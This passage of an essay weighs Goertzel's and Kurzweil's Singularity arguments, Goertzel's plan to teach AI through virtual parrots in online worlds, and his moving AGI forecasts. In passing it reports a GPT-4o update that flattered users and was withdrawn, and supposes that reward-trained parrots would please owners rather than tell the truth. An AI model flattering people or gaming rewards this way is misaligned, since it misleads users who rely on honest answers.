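| 10 points, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on | 118.3 | 129.3 | No ceiling, but 12,367 steps to reach 200 |
| 10 points every time | 130 | 200 | No ceiling, steady growth |
| 10 percent every time | 133 | 259 | No ceiling, ever larger gains |

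In every row, each mind builds a better one. Only the last row looks like a Singularity, and even that depends on how long each step takes. If every step takes ten years, reaching 259 takes a century. If the first step takes a year and each later step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps fit into two years.

Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that it might fail, for example if a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain and then to a 2.5 percent gain.

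McDermott (2012) pressed this point himself in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objecting that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each step as a gain of at least some fixed amount, which rules out the first row of the table. Chalmers is right about the logic, but his definition doesn't guarantee that real machines will improve by that amount, and he agrees that the proportionality thesis is the real issue.

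Chalmers's evidence for this claim is thin. He argues that small differences in design ability produce large differences in what people design, and compares Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that the pattern holds through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person at designing computers was small.

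Fast growth in the past is also a poor guide to future growth. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and projected an infinite population by 2026, but the actual population is a little over eight billion.

McDermott's fourth objection therefore holds against the words "without limit". It is a weaker objection to the Singularity, which needs a great deal of improvement but not an infinite amount. If each step improved a machine by 10 percent, 49 steps would take it past a hundred times the human score. By 2012 the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. According to Chalmers, McDermott agreed that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for a civilisation were also the most that is possible, and allowed that there might be hundreds of machines above human level. Chalmers adds that such machines, run fast enough, might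 do the work of the Manhattan Project in a second, which would transform the world even if no machine became more intelligent.

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

The chain also slows down if machines can do only part of the work of building their successors, because the work left to people limits the overall speed. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. At 90 percent, the example Thorstad uses to explain bottlenecks, it would go ten times as fast.

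More computing power may also add less intelligence than expected. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. A commenter on *Rebooting the Singularity* raised the same problem for language models. The co-author replied that extra copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel, rather than all trying to improve the accuracy of one. That answers the worry about the amount of research, but not the question of how much cleverer each new generation would be.

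Researchers have tried to measure whether the steps shrink. They usually use *r*, the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of the total research put into it. If AI does all the research and twice the performance means twice the researchers, each doubling takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1 and more time when it is below 1. For software that solves one standard kind of optimisation problem, an estimate corrected in the discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity* has a 90 percent range of 0.82 to 2.42. Most of that range is above 1, which favours Goertzel, but it does not rule out a slowdown.

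### Whether such books do harm

McDermott's last objection was that books like Kurzweil's encourage hype. He had reason to worry, because he had warned of an AI winter in 1984 and then watched funding fall. According to Proulx's summary, Goertzel concludes by crediting Kurzweil with getting the public enthusiastic about AGI. Both men describe the same effect, but they disagree about what follows when enthusiasm exceeds results.

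McDermott had good historical evidence for his case. Chalmers, who takes the Singularity seriously, describes a long series of optimistic predictions by pioneers of various methods, each followed by disappointment. Goertzel's 2007 remark that a Singularity by 2020 was "patently achievable" belongs in that series. But no general collapse in AI funding followed Kurzweil's book, and the boom of the 2020s came from systems that people could use.

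In 2012 McDermott gave another reason for wanting less talk of the Singularity: he thought environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war deserved the attention more. Chalmers answered that even a 1 percent chance of a Singularity within a century would justify a hundred people thinking hard about it, leaving millions free to think about the environment. That is a good answer about how to divide attention, but it doesn't address the complaint about hype, that confident dates mislead people who can't check them.

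### McDermott on language

*Level-headed* closes the issue that contains Goertzel's essay. Its abstract mentions neither Goertzel nor Kurzweil and gives no sign that the paper is a rejoinder, but it does bear on the dispute. Charniak and McDermott doubt that human-level intelligence is a well-defined goal. They also call it parochial to focus on getting a computer to solve brain teasers as well as an average scientist, because this overlooks language. They say language plays a crucial part in everything people do, a part that "we understand hardly at all on a computational level". They are optimistic that researchers will eventually work it out, though "not without new ideas".

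New ideas were needed, and the transformer was one of them. Language models now converse, translate and summarise well enough that few people would still say language is what AI lacks. But their developers did not have to explain how language works to build them. They can state every arithmetic operation a model performs and still be unable to say why it produced one word rather than another. The claim that people hardly understand language computationally has therefore held up better than the models' fluency would suggest.

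This is very close to what McDermott predicted for a scanned brain, a system that works without anyone understanding how. It has also allowed a test of Goertzel's reply that digital minds are easier to study. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside a language model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. Nobody could do that experiment so cleanly on a person. Goertzel was right that digital minds are easier to study, but several years of such work have explained only fragments of what the models do, and their abilities have grown much faster than researchers' understanding of them.

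## The faster route: AI taught by people in virtual worlds

Goertzel guesses that AGI will arrive by some other means "well before" anyone can scan a brain closely enough to copy it. He gives no probability for this and admits that AI software might also stall for a long time. His own approach is to combine many AI methods in one design and teach the system through simulated bodies in online worlds, where millions of people could talk to it.

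At least one other reader of Kurzweil made the same guess. *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, describes his predictions as about as good as anyone could make so far ahead, but calls them "too conservative" on this one point. The commentator recalls Kurzweil saying that no other reviewer of his earlier book had called him too cautious.

### A mind built from several methods

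Goertzel calls his approach integrative because it combines methods from computer science with ideas from cognitive science about how the parts of a mind fit together. Novamente's design had one component that reasoned about uncertain facts, another that evolved small programs by trial and selection, and a third that directed the system's attention. All three worked on the same store of knowledge. Suppose this system controls a virtual dog that has to learn to fetch. The evolutionary component can try sequences of movements until one earns a reward, and the reasoning component can then infer that what worked with a ball should work with a stick.

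The argument for combining methods is that each one alone faces too many possibilities, whether programs to try or conclusions to draw. A reasoning component that rules out hopeless programs makes the search much shorter. Nobody had shown that this would work for a whole mind, and components can pass on mistakes as easily as useful results.

Goertzel also thought that, after reaching human level, an engineered system would be better at improving itself than a copied brain. Its builders would know what each component did, so the system could replace one without changing the others. They could also write down its goals, and the system could check any planned change against them. A brain is harder to edit because evolution did not arrange it for that purpose, and a person's goals are stored in the same connections as their memories and habits.

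The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A written goal helps only if the system still interprets it as its builders intended, and that interpretation may change as the system learns. Language models, the approach that has advanced fastest, lack the advantage Goertzel claimed for his own approach. They have the same problem as the brain, because developers train one huge network and cannot locate its goals.

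Goertzel is still confident that an AGI could improve itself. In a 2026 podcast debate (Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*), he says that a human-level AGI could make itself 10 to 100 times more efficient just by rewriting its software. He expects it to be well above human level within 6 to 12 months, and says it might take only a week if it weren't cautious about altering itself. He is less sure what goals it would have. He says a superintelligence might come to hold compassionate values even if it started out nasty, but he has tried to convince himself of this and hasn't "quite managed to yet".

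### Millions of talking parrots

The essay's teaching plan goes like this:

1. A company releases millions of talking parrots into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people move around as animated characters.
2. Each parrot keeps its own memories, but all of them share one knowledge base, so a word that one parrot learns becomes available to the others.
3. The parrots learn language from two kinds of feedback. Users reward them for speaking well, and they find out whether they got what they asked for. A parrot that asks for a cracker and receives a hat has evidence that it chose the wrong words.
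4. Once the parrots talk well enough, the company moves the system into humanoid characters, which can hold more demanding conversations.

A parrot is a clever choice for the first product because people don't expect much of its conversation. Its simulated body, which Goertzel calls virtual embodiment, lets it connect words to things and actions. It can connect "under" to flying under a table, for example, while a program that reads only text can relate the word only to other words. IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008) adds that working in a virtual world spares developers the constant trouble that physical sensors and motors cause. But a parrot can't learn much about "wet" or "crumpled" in a world without realistic liquids or cloth.

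If a million owners each typed 1,000 words a day to their parrots, the shared knowledge base would take in roughly 365 billion words a year. At that rate, the owners would have needed about 30 years to type as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024. That was about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. But they would have needed less than three hours to type 100 million words, which is perhaps as many as a child hears in its first dozen years. The plan therefore had more than enough teachers for an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a child, but far too few for the kind that eventually worked, and nobody had either kind in 2007.

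Some people would enjoy teaching a virtual parrot nonsense, but Goertzel did not think these pranksters would ruin the project. He gave the example of a Google search for "giraffe". Anyone can publish a false page about giraffes, but Google ranks pages partly by the links other people make to them, and few people link to the false ones.

Microsoft ran a similar experiment in March 2016. It put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day, users had it posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it down. A large crowd outweighs scattered pranksters, but a small group that acts together can do a lot of damage unless somebody filters what the system learns.

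Sincere users can also teach an AI bad habits. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. A parrot that learned from treats would have had the same incentive to please its owner rather than tell the truth. Goertzel's Google comparison doesn't help here, because the bad lesson comes from the majority.

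The parrots also needed a virtual world to live in. Goertzel pictured a 3D internet by 2015, but in that year most people still used flat pages and apps, increasingly on their phones. Minecraft and Roblox did attract huge numbers of people to virtual worlds, but they went there to play rather than as a substitute for the web.

### From better language to general intelligence

Even if the parrots had learned to talk well, Goertzel would still have had to get from talking parrots to general intelligence. This is the weakest step in his plan, and he argues only that it is plausible.

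It is reasonable to think that a system has to learn more about the world to keep improving at conversation as conversations get harder. A good answer to whether a vase will break if it falls takes some knowledge of glass and gravity as well as English. To persuade or comfort a person, a speaker needs some idea of what that person believes and wants.

But the parrots might have stopped improving long before that. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned people's statements into questions, and some users felt that it understood them. A parrot could likewise earn plenty of treats with a few hundred charming phrases. The other kind of feedback, whether the parrot gets what it asked for, is harder to game but covers only what a parrot wants. Digital Trends lists the goals Novamente planned to give its virtual pets, which included food, exercise,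 new experiences, safety and affection. A pet could satisfy all of them without learning algebra. Moving to humanoid characters would widen the range of conversation, but the designers would still have to supply goals that required more general thinking.

### From Novamente's pets to Hyperon

Novamente started with simpler animals. According to HowStuffWorks, it planned to start selling virtual dogs and monkeys in October 2007, with parrots to follow, and Goertzel said the company had already created a "fully functioning animal brain". The pets were supposed to learn by statistical methods, from their owners and from one another. Two years after the planned launch, Goertzel showed a demonstration in Second Life at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The parrot plan depended on commercial success to supply millions of teachers. The pets never became a mass-market product, so the plan failed commercially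 and its teaching method remains untested.

In 2008 Goertzel turned part of Novamente's software into OpenCog, an open-source project that other researchers could build on. When Dambrot (2011) interviewed him, he was still pursuing much the same idea, applying OpenCog to characters in virtual worlds. His team later used parts of OpenCog in Sophia, a humanoid robot famous for its television appearances, though many of its answers were scripted. On his CV, Goertzel (2021) lists his main post as head of SingularityNET, which runs a decentralised marketplace for AI services, and his other roles include chairman of the OpenCog Foundation.

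Goertzel described Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, to UX Magazine as a framework for AGI. It combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. The plan is recognisably the one from 2007, but neural networks have a much larger role.

Neither OpenCog nor Hyperon has produced a system with close to the range of a commercial language model. Goertzel still told Shapira, "I think I can get there before these guys anyway", meaning the big technology companies and the Chinese government. His projects never had a budget close to theirs, which explains part of the gap. But the companies had to show results to get that money. OpenAI's GPT-2 was cheap to train in 2019 by later standards, and its coherent paragraphs helped convince people that larger models were worth paying for. By then, OpenCog had been running for 11 years without a comparable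 result.

### The moving date

In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) said that predicting what will happen is much easier than predicting when, and remarked that Microsoft couldn't even tell how long its next version of Windows would take. He then gave 2020 as his date for AGI, or five years if someone funded Novamente properly.

Goertzel's best-known forecast came from his 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The version that IEET posted in August 2008 had "Nine Years" in the title, and at the 2009 summit he said he had seven years left (The New Atlantis, 2009). He therefore kept to a target of about 2016 for three years. The New Atlantis also noted that he expected it to take ten years only if people really tried.

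After 2016 passed without AGI, Goertzel moved his date. In early 2024 he told Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that AGI was three to eight years away (2027 to 2032). The NESS (2024), a sceptics' society, reported a bolder forecast, with superintelligence arriving in the same period. The notes to a later podcast by Jeff Wilser give one to three years. In January 2026, in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) called AGI that year "possible, not probable" and gave 2027–28 as his best guess. In the debate with Shapira he backed Kurzweil's date of 2029 but said it might be 2027 or 2032.

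Between 2006 and 2024, his forecast date for AGI moved 11 to 16 years later, slipping almost as fast as time passed. Since 2024, nearly all his estimates have stayed within the same range, which is a better sign, although the period is short.

When Shapira suggested that the first forecast was simply a decade early, Goertzel answered that humanity had not really tried until ChatGPT led companies and governments to take AGI seriously. If the ten years began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they end in 2032, the last year of his 2024 range. This defence is partly right, because spending on AI did rise enormously and progress sped up with it. But a forecast that depends on people really trying is hard to prove wrong, since any failure can be blamed on too little effort. The companies now trying have also put most of their money into language models, so AGI by 2032 would not show that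 Novamente had needed only funding.

Shapira then asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to reach human-level AI in 2029. Goertzel replied that Kurzweil's curves already included human reluctance, because investors put serious money into a technology only after it has been shown to work, and past growth in computing reflects that habit. This is a good defence of Kurzweil, but it also means that Goertzel's "ten years" left out the reluctance that, by his own account, Kurzweil's curves depended on.

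Other AGI researchers were more cautious than Goertzel. Twenty-one people at an AGI conference answered the 2009 survey by Baum and colleagues, which asked when AI would pass the Turing test, do the work of a third-grade pupil, do research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass humans. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of passing the Turing test by about 2040, more than 20 years after Goertzel's target. Respondents disagreed strongly about the timing of these milestones and even about their order. Like Goertzel, a majority preferred an integrative approach to one built around a single technique. Such a small sample from an AGI conference was weak evidence that the wider field agreed with him, and the single technique behind language models has since gone much further than the majority expected.

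### Language models and simulated worlds

Like the parrots, language models learn from vast numbers of people and from human feedback. Goertzel deserves credit for seeing in 2007 that the online public could supply knowledge that programmers could not write down. But he expected people to teach the machine in conversation, whereas language models learned mostly from text that people had already written for one another. That text was available in far greater quantity and didn't depend on people buying virtual pets.

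Feedback also came later and on a smaller scale than in his plan. In 2022, OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued a text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Feedback made the models much more useful, but most of their knowledge of language came from earlier training on text.

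It was uncertain whether better language would lead to broader ability, but this has gone better than sceptics of the parrot plan had reason to expect. Language models went on from text to programming and mathematics without having a body. That supports Goertzel's hunch that progress in language would bring many other abilities with it, but it counts against the idea that the learner has to act in a world first.

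Goertzel thinks language models won't become AGI through further scaling alone. He told Shapira that they lack grounding in reality, have poor long-term memory and recombine their training material in shallow ways. He also objects that developers train a model and then freeze it, whereas a brain learns all the time, as the parrots would have done. That is a real difference between language models and the parrots, but the complaint about shallowness is much less convincing now. In January 2026 Goertzel himself predicted that AI would contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems that year, perhaps including the Millennium Prize problems. That September, OpenAI announced its proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

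Goertzel sees support for the integrative approach in how companies now combine language models with other software. A program that checks proofs or runs code can catch a model's mistakes, and he told Shapira that leaked code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code contained 600,000 lines of such software. These systems are integrated to some extent, but the language model still does most of the reasoning. In the design Goertzel prefers, the language model would be a "knowledge oracle" that a separate central system queries.

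Researchers are again using simulated worlds to test and train AI. The Transmitter describes a project that released 1,000 agents into Minecraft to see what they would do together, and some who saw the results thought the approach might lead to AGI. The AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These games involve exploring a strange world and learning its rules, which is close to what Goertzel wanted from his virtual animals, though Astra did not develop in a virtual world.

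The system most like the parrots is probably SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025. It looks at the screen of a 3D game, takes instructions in ordinary language and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing, then practised by itself while Google's language model Gemini set it tasks and scored its attempts. It can follow instructions in games it never trained on. But SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, so it could use language before it had a virtual body, and another AI taught it after the first stage.
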